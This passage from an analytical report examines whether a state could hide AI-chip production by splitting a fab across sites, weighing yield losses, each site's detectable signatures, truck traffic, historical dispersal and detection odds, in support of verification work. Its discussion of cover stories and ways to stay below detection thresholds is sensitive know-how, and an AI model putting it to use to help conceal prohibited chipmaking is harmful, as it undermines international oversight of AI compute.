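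More recent evidence also suggests that a company can move a complete process to a distant site. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making trial wafers on a 4 nm process in April 2024, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). That October, the head of TSMC's American business said the fab's yield was 4 percent higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. In early 2026, TSMC's chief executive said only that key measures in Arizona were approaching those of advanced production in Taiwan, according to Wang and Kuo's *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. He may have been referring to different measures or a broader range of work.

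These successes are more relevant to a state that wants to copy a whole fab than to one that wants to divide it. In Arizona and at Intel's new factories, each wafer still went through the whole loop in one building. A state could perfect its process at a complete fab and then divide the machines among several sites, which would spare it much of the early learning. But it couldn't copy the process exactly, because wafers would wait much longer between steps done at different sites.

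### The MEMS Exchange

The most extensive experiment in sending unfinished wafers between sites was the MEMS Exchange, the American network whose members could refuse wafers that might contaminate their machines. MEMS, or microelectromechanical systems, are tiny mechanical devices, such as motion sensors and microphones, made on silicon wafers with many of the same tools as chips. The Corporation for National Research Initiatives, a non-profit in Virginia, started the network in 1999 with DARPA's support.

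A customer designed a sequence of steps on the network's website, and the wafers travelled to whichever sites could carry out each step. *Toward determining cost, quality, and turn-around time of MEMS devices* (Benard, Gabriel and Huff, 2000) describes how customers could see measurements online in nearly real time, and how the network logged the cost of late information, materials and equipment. *Modeling a network of MEMS fabrication sites* (Benard and Huff, 2001) reports that the network had completed more than 160 custom runs after two and a half years. By then, Benard and Huff were simulating the whole network to predict delivery dates and schedule work. The network also developed alignment marks so that a lithography machine at one site could line up its pattern with one printed at another.

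The final report to DARPA, *A Widely-Accessible Distributed MEMS Processing Environment* (Huff, 2012), records more than 70 participating sites and 2,621 process runs submitted by July 2012. A major goal of the network was to show that separate sites could make MEMS devices "without degradation in either quality or yield". Huff, who directed the network, writes that it had shown this many times and that using several foundries had become routine for MEMS.

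At first, nearly all the network's processing took place at scattered university sites, but by 2012 its own staff did most of it, either in their own facility or at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Huff explains that prices, quality and turnaround times were usually better at these two sites. *Our Mission* still describes the organisation, now called MNX, as relying mostly on its own facilities.

Huff's two findings are compatible, because several sites can make a good device together even if doing the work in one or two places is better on average. The report gives no yield figures to support the first finding, and Huff was writing for the agency that had paid for the work. The move away from other sites also doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because a university laboratory may be slower and less consistent than a professional facility next door.

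Huff's explanation of the delays is more useful for judging a dispersed fab. The delays came mostly from diagnosing problems partway through a run, and solutions took anywhere from less than a day to weeks. So even with simple devices and good shared records, diagnosis caused more delay than moving the wafers.

The MEMS devices were also simple. Huff mentions one run with a single mask that took about 7 days and another with four masks that took 21. A current logic process has about 80 mask layers. If every crossing between sites ruined 0.5 percent of devices, a four-mask process that left the main site for each lithography step would involve eight crossings and ruin about 4 percent of devices, which nobody would notice in a small batch of prototypes. An 80-layer process would involve 160 crossings and ruin about 55 percent. MEMS features are also often micrometres wide, so a particle that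 would ruin a transistor might not harm them. Most customers wanted a few working prototypes, while a chip factory has to keep improving the same process for months.

In the slides *NanoSensor Fabrication* (2017), Huff points out that digital circuits are the least sensitive to small manufacturing variations. MEMS devices are more sensitive. For example, the flow through a tiny channel depends on the fourth power of its radius, so a 10 percent error in the radius changes the flow by about 40 percent. A digital transistor can tolerate more variation in its dimensions because it only has to switch on or off. However, this tolerance doesn't help if a particle breaks a wire, and an AI processor has billions of wires and transistors that could fail. Huff also notes that chip foundries, unlike MEMS makers, already have everything "under one roof", and warns that changing foundries is very costly.

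### Whether shared data and AI could replace a shared site

The MEMS Exchange worked with the software of its time. A state splitting a fab across several sites today could put every machine's records in one database and have AI analyse them, so its engineers might not need to be in the same building.

Recent work at IBM gives this idea some support. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), in *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, trained a model on the histories of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York, covering hundreds of steps. It used basic records, such as which machine and recipe processed each wafer and when. The model predicts how many defects a wafer will have from the part of its route completed so far. Each step then gets a score:

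score of step k = prediction after step k − prediction after step k − 1.

A step with a large positive score is a suspected cause of defects. With some extra information, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured defect densities. For one bad wafer, the score jumped at two points, both of which were unusually long waits at particular machines.

Three sites could easily pool records like these, so the method doesn't require a single building. But in this case it found long waits, and a dispersed fab would add waiting at every layer. The researchers describe the long waits they found as potential causes and did not report an experiment to confirm them.

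They also warn that there are so many possible routes that engineers may have only one wafer for a given combination of conditions. Idé and Miyaguchi, who improved the scoring method in their later paper, also say that it is difficult to collect enough data to cover all the combinations, and that diagnosis across a whole fab still depends heavily on experts working by hand. Dispersal would add vehicles, loads, unpacking rooms and travel times to each wafer's history, and with 120 crossings, practically every lot would have a unique history.

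AI could also fill in some of the missing measurements. In virtual metrology, a model uses a machine's sensor readings to estimate film thickness, line width or etch depth on wafers that nobody measured. According to *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), this remains difficult because the models have few real measurements to learn from, machines drift over time, and a model trained on one machine may not suit another. Virtual metrology would also miss anything the sensors don't detect. An etcher's pressure gauge won't register a particle that landed on the wafer in a truck, though sensors inside the carrier could record shaking and humidity.

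These are fairly small, specialised models, and more capable AI could probably take over much of the experts' work. It could choose better experiments and so reduce the number of cycles. If it cut five cycles to three, a fab with separate lithography would need 315 days, less than the 375 that a single-site fab would need without AI. A single-site fab with the same AI would need only 225 days, so dispersal would still add 90 days, but a state that cared mainly about secrecy might accept the delay.

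Better analysis can't make up for missing measurements. If every bad lot came on the same truck and went through the same chamber, engineers would need a new experiment to separate the two causes, however good their model was, and the wafers in that experiment would have to travel too. Even if they proved that a six-hour wait was ruining a surface, they would still have to find a way to protect it or move the two machines back into the same building.

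## What each partial site still reveals

A government might accept slow production and lost wafers to keep its chipmaking secret, but only if outsiders couldn't tell what each building was for. A complete fab has many signatures that corroborate one another, while a partial site has fewer, and some of those would also fit a factory that makes solar cells or circuit boards.

### The lithography site

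The reference plant makes 600,000 exposures a month. At 15 minutes per lot, with scanners busy 90 percent of the time, it needs nine or ten scanners. With 20 EUV layers, three or four of those would be EUV machines. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the rated speed of its NXE:3800E as 220 wafers an hour, and at that speed two EUV machines might be enough. All the lithography could therefore fit in one medium-sized building, along with the machines that coat and develop the resist, the measuring tools and a store of masks.

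An EUV scanner uses a lot of electricity for one machine, but not for a factory. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation* puts the NXE:3800E at 5.5 kWh each time a wafer passes through, so at full speed it draws

220 wafers an hour × 5.5 kWh = 1,210 kW, or about 1.2 MW.

TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* gives almost the same figure by a different method, up to 10.2 GWh per machine per year, or an average of 1.16 MW. Four such scanners would draw about 5 MW, which is unremarkable for an industrial building.

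Delivery is much more conspicuous. Shipping one EUV scanner takes three Boeing 747s, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to the US Congress. ASML's newest "High-NA" model, which prints finer features, needs 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, and AnandTech's *ASML's First High-NA EUV Litho Scanner Arrives At Intel* reports that Intel had to build a taller extension to house the three-storey machine. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* puts its weight at about 150 tonnes (330,000 pounds). Installing the first one took 250 engineers and six months, according to a reader's comment on the Czech site Cnews.cz that appears to quote ASML.

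ASML also returns to upgrade and service its scanners after they are installed. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports a significant number of upgrades in 2025 to NXE:3800E scanners already running in customers' fabs. McGuire believes China probably couldn't keep even its deep-ultraviolet scanners running without ASML's servicing. If he is right, a scanner that disappeared from ASML's service records would soon stop working, unless its owner had found another source of parts and skills.

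The rest of the site is less distinctive. EUV scanners need a steady flow of hydrogen to protect their mirrors, and the lasers in older machines need fluorine and rare gases. The waste is mostly solvent, used resist and alkaline developer, much like a display factory's. The floor has to be exceptionally stiff, and satellite images might show this while the foundations are open but not afterwards. A display plant, a research laboratory or a mask maker could look similar from the road.

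An EUV scanner is useful only for making advanced chips or developing ways to make them, so an inspector who found an undeclared one would need little other evidence. Deep-ultraviolet scanners have many lawful uses, but ten of them in a building without etchers would still be strange, because commercial chipmakers don't separate the two.

### The etch and deposition site

Most layers need several films and at least one etch, so this site would have the most machines. It would also need furnaces, cleaning tools, and a lower floor full of vacuum pumps and equipment that destroys waste gas. A gas yard would sit outside, set apart for safety. Deliveries would include silane for growing films, fluorocarbons for etching, nitrogen trifluoride for cleaning the chambers, and tungsten hexafluoride for metal contacts.

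Some of these fluorinated gases hardly occur in nature, so air sampling downwind could in principle detect a leak. But equipment like TSMC's destroys most such emissions, and display factories release some of the same gases. A positive sample would give inspectors a district to look at more closely, but it wouldn't prove that anyone there was making AI chips. The wastewater contains fluoride, which a treatment plant turns into a chalky sludge, but so does wastewater from solar-cell makers that clean silicon with hydrofluoric acid.

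A solar or display factory is no longer a good cover story once someone sees the machines. Solar cells are roughly square and display panels can be metres wide, while these machines handle round wafers 300 mm across. McGuire notes that advanced chips use only that size, though most fabs making chips at 90 nm or finer also have 300 mm tools. The best cover story for this site is therefore a lawful fab for older chips, although the missing scanners weaken it.

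The machines are easier to get than EUV scanners. McGuire writes that five American, Dutch and Japanese firms hold 80 to 85 percent of the whole equipment market and 100 percent of the market for advanced etch and deposition tools. The 100 percent figure is probably too high for etching, because the Chinese firm AMEC has sold etchers for advanced processes. By McGuire's own figures, Chinese toolmakers held 14 percent of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020.

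### The wiring and polishing site

The appearance of a site that finishes wafers started elsewhere depends on where the process is split. If the site makes all the metal wiring, it has its own scanners, etchers and deposition chambers, and an inspector would recognise it as a fab. The owner would probably have to declare it as a fab that makes something else. The clearest sign that the declaration is false would be the incoming wafers, which already have finished transistors and come from an undeclared site.

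A building used only for plating and polishing would be plainer, with copper baths, rows of polishing machines and a large ultrapure-water plant. It would still need a few deposition chambers to cap the polished copper. Its electricity use would be modest and its water use high for the floor area.

Chip fabs plate wafers with copper and polish them. Circuit-board factories also plate copper, and makers of lenses, hard disks and blank wafers also polish, but few other industries do both to one product in a cleanroom. Wastewater or sludge containing copper and very fine abrasive particles would therefore be good evidence of chipmaking, if inspectors could get a sample. It couldn't show how advanced the chips were, because fabs have used copper wiring since the late 1990s.

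### The packaging and test site

The packaging and test site could pass most easily as an ordinary business, because many lawful companies grind, saw, bond and test chips, and the equipment is widely available. ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging, the XT:260, only in 2025, and it also serves makers of image sensors and displays. The site needs some water for sawing and grinding, and its cleanrooms can be less strict than those at the other sites. Testing uses a lot of power, since an AI processor can draw hundreds of watts, but a few hundred processors under test would need less power than one EUV scanner.

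The memory is harder to explain innocently. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging method that joins it to the processor. A plant that received this memory in bulk without declaring any AI processors would look suspicious. Memory shipments would be weaker evidence if a state could make its own high-bandwidth memory, and China already has a large producer of ordinary memory, CXMT.

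The packaging and test site is the only one with finished AI processors, so an inspector there can pick up a chip and identify it. At the other sites, the inspector has to infer the product from machines, chemicals or half-made wafers.

### What shrinks, what stays and what grows

Splitting a fab changes these signals in different ways.

| Group | Signal | Effect of splitting the fab | Reliability as evidence |
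|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks per site | Electricity | Each site draws a fraction of the total | Good for finding large sites, poor for identifying small ones |
| | Heat | Smaller cooling equipment at each site | Poor alone, since many factories give off heat |
| | Water | Falls most at the lithography site, least where there is polishing | Moderate, but recycling reduces it |
| | Floor area | Several medium buildings replace a very large one | Poor alone |
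| Does not shrink | Rare machines | The same number of scanners, or more | Very strong for EUV, moderate for older scanners |
| | Makers' service visits | Each machine needs as much care as before | Strong while the makers are foreign and cooperate |
| | Distinctive gases | The same total, delivered to fewer than all the sites | Moderate, since display and solar plants buy some of them |
| Grows in total | Cleanrooms | Every site needs its own air handling and changing rooms | Moderate, since other industries build cleanrooms |
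| | Cleaning and measuring tools | Every site has to check and clean what it receives | Fairly strong, since few firms make the best measuring tools |
| | Backup utilities | Every site needs spare power, pure water and nitrogen | Weak alone, useful in combination |
| | Staff | More technicians, guards and maintenance crews | Unpredictable, but sometimes decisive |

Measuring tools deserve more attention from verifiers than they usually get. According to ASML, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for certain measuring and inspection systems in January 2025. Some of the extra purchases that dispersal requires would therefore leave a government record. McGuire says the five big equipment firms supply the entire market for such tools.

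### Seeing a site and recognising it

A satellite photograph can show that a building exists without revealing what happens inside. McGuire gives examples from China, where the chip plants are in plain view but outsiders disagree about what they make. Some are affiliated with Huawei and are often across the street from plants under US sanctions. Others are new plants of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and are working on 28 nm chips according to the public record. McGuire says the evidence suggests that the SMIC plants are pushing well below 28 nm.

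This problem is worse for partial sites because more ordinary factories resemble them. Suppose a country has 100 factories that look like complete fabs from outside, one of them secret, and analysts have a test that flags 90 percent of secret sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful ones. They will usually have about six buildings to investigate, probably including the secret fab. Now suppose the secret fab is split into four partial sites among 2,000 similar-looking factories. The same test flags about 100 lawful factories and three or four secret ones, so only about one flagged building in 29 is real. These counts and error rates are invented, but any test that sometimes flags lawful factories will flag more of them when there are more lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about data centres, where smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and there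 are more candidates to check.

### The case for dispersal

Splitting a fab across several sites could make each one too small for satellites to detect reliably. Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter* puts EUV at only 10 percent of a fab's electricity use. The reference plant's 200,000 EUV exposures a month would use 1.1 GWh, an average of about 1.5 MW, so the whole plant might draw around 15 MW. Three equal sites would each draw 5 MW, plus whatever the duplicated equipment needs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. On this estimate, the split would take the plant from above the threshold to below it, but a chip factory isn't a data centre, and its gas yard and scrubbers might reveal it at a lower power.

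The sites would also be among many lawful fabs. By McGuire's figures, almost 60 percent of the fabs for older chips that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 are in China. These fabs buy the same gases and many of the same machines. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts China's share at 33 percent, or roughly 175 machines. Immersion scanners, the best deep-ultraviolet type, print through a film of water. China bought 15 to 20 of them a year in 2021 and 2022 but 90 in 2024, and ten would be a small part of that 2024 total.

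Older machines are even harder to track. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, many with new owners. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that older ASML equipment appeared at Chinese auctions as recently as October 2025, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese fabs upgrade older scanners through the grey market. A state that made its own etchers, bought used scanners and accepted low yields could put each part of the process in a separate building with a believable lawful purpose, and an inspector who visited one of them might see nothing forbidden.

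### Why lithography stays concentrated

The case for splitting production is persuasive for etching, polishing and packaging, but less so for lithography, because an owner can't divide a scanner. The reference plant needs 600,000 exposures a month however many buildings it occupies. Spreading ten scanners evenly across five sites would make each site smaller, but the owner would still need all ten and would have to duplicate the coating machines and measuring tools.

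Tracing currently works very well for EUV scanners. ASML is the only manufacturer, and it told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. The trade press can track the newest machines individually. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) lists the locations of the first five High-NA scanners and names Intel as the almost certain destination of the sixth. Intelligence agencies with access to ASML's order book and air-cargo records should be able to trace every EUV scanner in the world at least as well.

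Immersion scanners are a weaker bottleneck. Exporting one outside the EU requires a licence, but China already has several hundred scanners of various ages. A licence is also a better record of a scanner's first buyer than of its current location. Inspectors would have to count the machines at declared fabs and compare the total with ASML's sales. A gap of ten machines would be suspicious, but inspectors could detect it only if there were good enough records of scrapped and resold machines.

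Dispersal also gives verifiers more chances. If each site has an independent probability p of being recognised, the chance that inspectors recognise at least one of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of four sites has a 30 percent chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. If a complete fab had a 70 percent chance of discovery, dividing it into four would lower the risk only if each part had less than about a 26 percent chance. These calculations treat the chances as independent, but they aren't, since one cover story could protect all four sites or one informant could expose them. Still, recognising one site would be more useful than the formula implies, because investigators could trace where its wafers come from and where they go.

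### Chinese scanners and the supplier trail

Tracing through ASML fails if a state can build its own scanners. China has moved towards this faster than many analysts expected, though it has got much further with deep-ultraviolet machines than with EUV.

In July 2026, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion scanners. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That forecast may still be roughly right. JP Morgan analysts warned that a handful of machines is very different from machines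 that run reliably over thousands of wafers, and Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

Twenty scanners a year would still matter to a secret fab. A version of the reference plant without EUV would print about 110 layers, which takes 17 scanners at 15 minutes per lot. Older dry scanners could print some of those layers. If the Chinese scanners were that fast, the output planned for 2027 would equip one such plant, although SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are already waiting for deliveries. Buying a scanner built in Shanghai also requires no export licence, customs declaration or visit from a Dutch engineer.

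Chinese chipmaking still uses some foreign parts and materials. The Financial Times found that the leading Chinese scanner uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). This gives verifiers a part to trace that very few firms can make, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses must have reached China despite the existing controls. Immersion resist may be better to trace. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of that market, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), and resist spoils in storage, so a fab has to keep buying it. However, lawful fabs buy the same resist and could pass some on.

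EUV is much further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had made no working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The builders had salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, some of which hid the final buyer. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it described as 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production.

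Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* reports that ASML has shown a 1,000-watt source and expects customers to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. If speed were proportional to light, a scanner with a 15-watt source would process about five wafers an hour. The reference plant needs 278 EUV exposures an hour, so it would need 56 of these scanners running without a break. The Shenzhen prototype nearly fills a factory floor by itself. The first Chinese-made EUV machines would therefore keep a secret fab out of ASML's records but make its lithography site enormous. As Chinese light sources improve, the site will shrink and become easier to hide.

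The Shenzhen project also shows that people can reveal secret work when suppliers can't. Its recruits worked under false names, and Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work. About six years after the programme began, Reuters still learned the prototype's location, condition and target dates from people who knew the project. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations, but reporters found its owners in corporate records, and job advertisements helped them find an address it shares with another lithography company. Neither discovery depended on ASML, but both came only after the machines existed.

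## The traffic between sites

A dispersed fab has to move wafers between its sites, so an observer might notice the traffic without recognising any of the buildings as part of a fab. The amount of traffic depends mainly on where in the process the owner splits production.

### From lots to trucks

If all lithography is done at a separate site, the reference plant has to move lots between sites 48,000 times a month, or 1,600 times a day. If a truck carries 40 lots, that takes 40 truckloads a day, 20 in each direction. Splitting production only once, between the transistors and the wiring, moves about 13 lots a day, so one truck every three days is enough.

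| Cut | Lots per day at 10,000 wafers a month | Truckloads per day | Truckloads per day at 500 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before packaging, or between transistors and wiring | 13 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Only the EUV layers (about 20) | 533 | 13 | 0.7 |
| All lithography, 60 layers | 1,600 | 40 | 2 |
| All lithography, 110 layers without EUV | 2,933 | 73 | 3.7 |
| Lithography, etch and deposition all apart, 60 layers | 2,400 | 60 | 3 |

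Each one-way trip would occupy a truck for about three hours, two for driving and one for loading and unloading. Forty trips a day would keep five trucks busy day and night, with three or four on the road at any moment. The owner would need about 21 drivers, each working five eight-hour shifts a week. The loads are light, since a full pod weighs roughly 8 kg and 40 of them weigh about 320 kg before packing.

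The load of 40 lots per truck is an assumption. Trucks carrying 100 lots would reduce the traffic to 16 trips a day, but the average lot would wait 90 minutes for a full load instead of 36, which would add four or five days to the cycle time.

Even 40 trips a day is modest for road freight. A large parcel depot handles far more, so an observer who only counted trucks would have little reason to pick out this site.

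### A plant that makes 500 wafers a month

A government that wanted AI chips for one secret project might need fewer than 10,000 wafers a month. At 500 wafers a month, the plant would start 20 lots a month, and doing lithography at a separate site would mean moving 80 lots a day, or two truckloads.

But making only two trips a day would greatly slow production. With one departure a day in each direction, the average lot would wait 12 hours for its truck, compared with the one hour allowed in the six-hour crossing. The extra 11 hours on each of 120 crossings would add 55 days, raising the cycle time from 105 days to 160. Keeping the average wait to an hour would require a vehicle to leave each site every two hours with three or four lots on board, for a total of 24 trips a day. That is more than half the traffic of a plant with twenty times the output.

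Lower output also does little to reduce the need for lithography machines. At 15 minutes per lot for each layer, 60 layers on 20 lots take 300 hours a month. One scanner could handle those hours, but the plant would still need an EUV scanner for the finest layers and at least one deep-ultraviolet scanner for the rest. At its rated speed, the EUV scanner would finish its month's work in about two days. The owner would have to obtain one of the most closely tracked machines in the world and leave it idle most of the time, with no spare if it broke down.

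A plant without EUV would need about 550 hours of exposures a month for its 110 layers. One immersion scanner could barely do that, though two would be safer. Inspectors comparing scanner sales with the machines at declared fabs would be looking for a gap of one or two scanners, which ordinary errors in the records could easily explain.

The output would still matter. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, so 6,000 wafers a year carry 360,000 of them. The number that work depends on the yield:

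| Assumption | Yield | Working chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mature process, no damage in transit | 70% | 252,000 |
| Mature process, 0.001 fatal defects per cm² per crossing | 27% | 97,000 |
| One year of learning, same damage in transit | 6% | 22,000 |

The last row multiplies the 16 percent yield from the learning model by the fraction that survives 120 crossings, 0.38. The middle row is close to the 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical training run across twenty data centres, but only about 0.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips would still have no known owner after further tracing, so a year's production from this plant could go unnoticed among them.

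Packaging might limit the plant's output before the wafers do. Each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so making 97,000 processors a year would take almost half a million stacks. The H100 is an old design by 2026, and fewer of the newest chips would do the same work.

### How the traffic differs from ordinary freight

Trucks serving a separate lithography site would be full in both directions and always carry the same kind of case, whereas most freight trucks return empty or with different cargo. They would run at the same rate day and night, including weekends and holidays, because the fab never stops and many of the wafers can't be held for long.

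The vehicles would probably have air suspension and heating, and each loading dock would need a clean area for packing and unpacking the pods. When one site stopped for maintenance or a road closed, activity at the other site would soon fall too, and trips might surge once work resumed.

Lawful businesses share most of these features. Movers of art and medical equipment use air suspension, and car factories receive parts at all hours. The combination is more unusual, especially between two buildings whose owners deny any connection. A plant split only between the transistor and wiring stages would show almost none of these features, because its one truck every three days could travel during normal working hours.

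### German aircraft factories in 1944

Wartime Germany dispersed its aircraft industry to protect it from bombing, and its experience helps show how much divided production depends on transport. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) describes a plan to break up 27 main plants into 729 small ones. By the end of the war, production had moved into about 300. One German industrialist estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers, including people to move, inspect and chase parts.

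*Air Power's Missed Opportunity* (McMorrow, 2018) describes how the planemaker Erla spread its work over an area about 100 miles by 100 miles and bought almost half its parts from subcontractors. German factories had also given up their stockpiles of parts to free floor space, so a late delivery could stop assembly.

Germany's dispersed aircraft production worked until the Allies bombed the railways heavily. The air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, although much of the growth came from earlier plans and spare capacity. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), records that weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Components were among the first goods affected because they travelled in small consignments that had to pass through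 the bombed marshalling yards. Factories could no longer get the parts they needed, and the Survey concluded that dispersal had "defeated itself".

The German case is good evidence that dispersed factories need reliable transport. A dispersed fab would need it even more, because a wafer would have to return to the lithography site for every layer, whereas aircraft parts mostly moved forward towards final assembly. But Germany's transport failed under bombing, and a peacetime government could keep a few trucks running without much trouble, so that failure is weak evidence that a secret fab would lack reliable transport.

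The German case also shows the limits of relying on intelligence. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that Allied knowledge of the aircraft industry was reasonably good through 1943 and got worse after the factories dispersed. The official Allied estimate of production in 1944 was 22,440 aircraft, little more than half the real number. Messerschmitt assembled parts of its Me 262 jet in wooden buildings hidden in forests, including one plant with 845 workers. The Allies never discovered the exact location of any of these factories, but photo interpreters did notice that the Germans were using a nearby motorway as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many jets beside it.

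### What could register the traffic

Satellites could photograph the loading docks repeatedly. If 20 trucks a day visit the reference plant's lithography site for an hour each, a photograph taken at a random moment has about an 83 percent chance of showing one. With one visit a day, the chance is 4 percent, and the site looks like any small business. A photograph also doesn't show where a truck came from, and an ordinary imaging satellite passes overhead too quickly to follow a two-hour drive.

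Published successes mostly involve places that analysts were already watching. Wasil and colleagues give the example of new tunnels at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. After the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined satellite images of three known nuclear sites and saw almost no activity (*Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran*). Yet that November the IAEA did not know the precise location of one Iranian enrichment plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

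Searching for unknown sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 10-megawatt limit for satellites, which comes from an image classifier that missed all four of the smaller data centres in its sample. That is only four sites, but the result gives little reason to expect satellites to find small partial sites on their own.

Road data would be better for connecting sites. Toll records, number-plate cameras and the tracking systems in commercial trucks could reveal a few vehicles going back and forth between the same two addresses day and night. But the suspected government controls most of these records and could withhold or alter them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on a hidden factory.

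Traffic between sites may be most useful for narrowing down a list of suspicious buildings. In the earlier example of four partial sites among 2,000 lookalikes, a test flagged about 100 lawful factories and three or four secret sites, which makes more than 5,000 possible pairs. If one lawful pair in a thousand had a similar shuttle between them, investigators would be left with about five innocent pairs and two or three real ones. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, however, and could be too low in an industrial region.

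Customs records would show the traffic between sites only if the wafers crossed a border. If a fab were split between two allied countries, every load would generate an export record and an import record, unless officials in both countries suppressed them. A fab split within one country might still import its machines and materials.

Even at borders, many smuggled chips go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that smugglers had taken the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the real total was 660,000, more than double the documented figure, and the top of its range was 1.6 million, more than five times the documented figure. These were finished chips under American export controls, and many of the cases became public only after the chips had left.

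The sites would also need to exchange measurements and records of which lots are in transit. An intelligence agency might notice that two supposedly unrelated buildings exchanged data around the clock, with peaks that matched the truck departures. Encryption would hide the content but not necessarily the pattern. But many lawful companies also connect their sites, and agencies rarely publish how often this kind of surveillance works. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how small a site signals intelligence could detect, because concealment can suppress the signals.

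Staff movements are another possible clue. A dispersed fab's best engineers would often travel between its sites to fix problems. Job advertisements, shared housing and regular trips by the same specialists could link the buildings. Outsiders would struggle to get this information in a closed country, but the specialists could become informants.

Suppose 500 people know enough to expose the plant and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

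1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent a year.

It rises to 45 percent with 20 percent more people, as in the German estimate. The owner could limit what each person knows. A driver might know both addresses but not what is in the cases, while a lithography engineer might know the product but not where the wafers go next. Investigators would then need several informants to understand the whole operation.

Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays and legally protects people who report financial crimes. In 2016 three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. A government hiding a fab could threaten employees or prevent them from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. Interviews would reach only the staff of declared sites, but some of them might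 know colleagues who had moved to an undeclared one.

### The chance of finding at least one site

Suppose inspectors would find a complete fab with probability 0.6, and each partial site with an independent probability p. Splitting the fab into six sites lowers the owner's risk only if

1 − (1 − p)⁶ < 0.6, so p < 1 − 0.4^(1/6) ≈ 0.14.

Each partial site must therefore be less than a quarter as likely to be found as the complete fab. The chance that inspectors find at least one site is 27 percent at p = 0.05, 47 percent at 0.10, and 74 percent at 0.20. If the trucks between sites give inspectors a separate 20 percent chance of discovering the operation, p has to be even lower, below about 0.11.

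An agreement may deter cheating without a very high chance of detection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies the idea, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that a party who wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating. The loss has to be at least 1.7 times the gain if the chance of detection is 60 percent, and 3.8 times if it is 27 percent.

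Real values of p are hard to find, but Iran's Amad programme, a secret effort to develop nuclear weapons around 2000, gives a rough idea. *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) lists 20 main sites. Nine were completely unknown to Western intelligence and the IAEA until early 2018, when Israel seized an archive of documents about the programme. Outsiders therefore knew something about at most 11 of the 20, or 55 percent.

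That is far above 0.14, and at p = 0.55 inspectors would almost certainly find at least one of six sites. But intelligence agencies had well over a decade to look, and nuclear weapons were a much higher priority than chip factories are now. *Unknown Amad Sites Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, adds in the notes to the original table that outsiders knew the location and some of the activities of only seven sites. The Allies found none of Messerschmitt's forest factories, which suggests a lower p, but they had only a few months to look.

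### When one site leads to another

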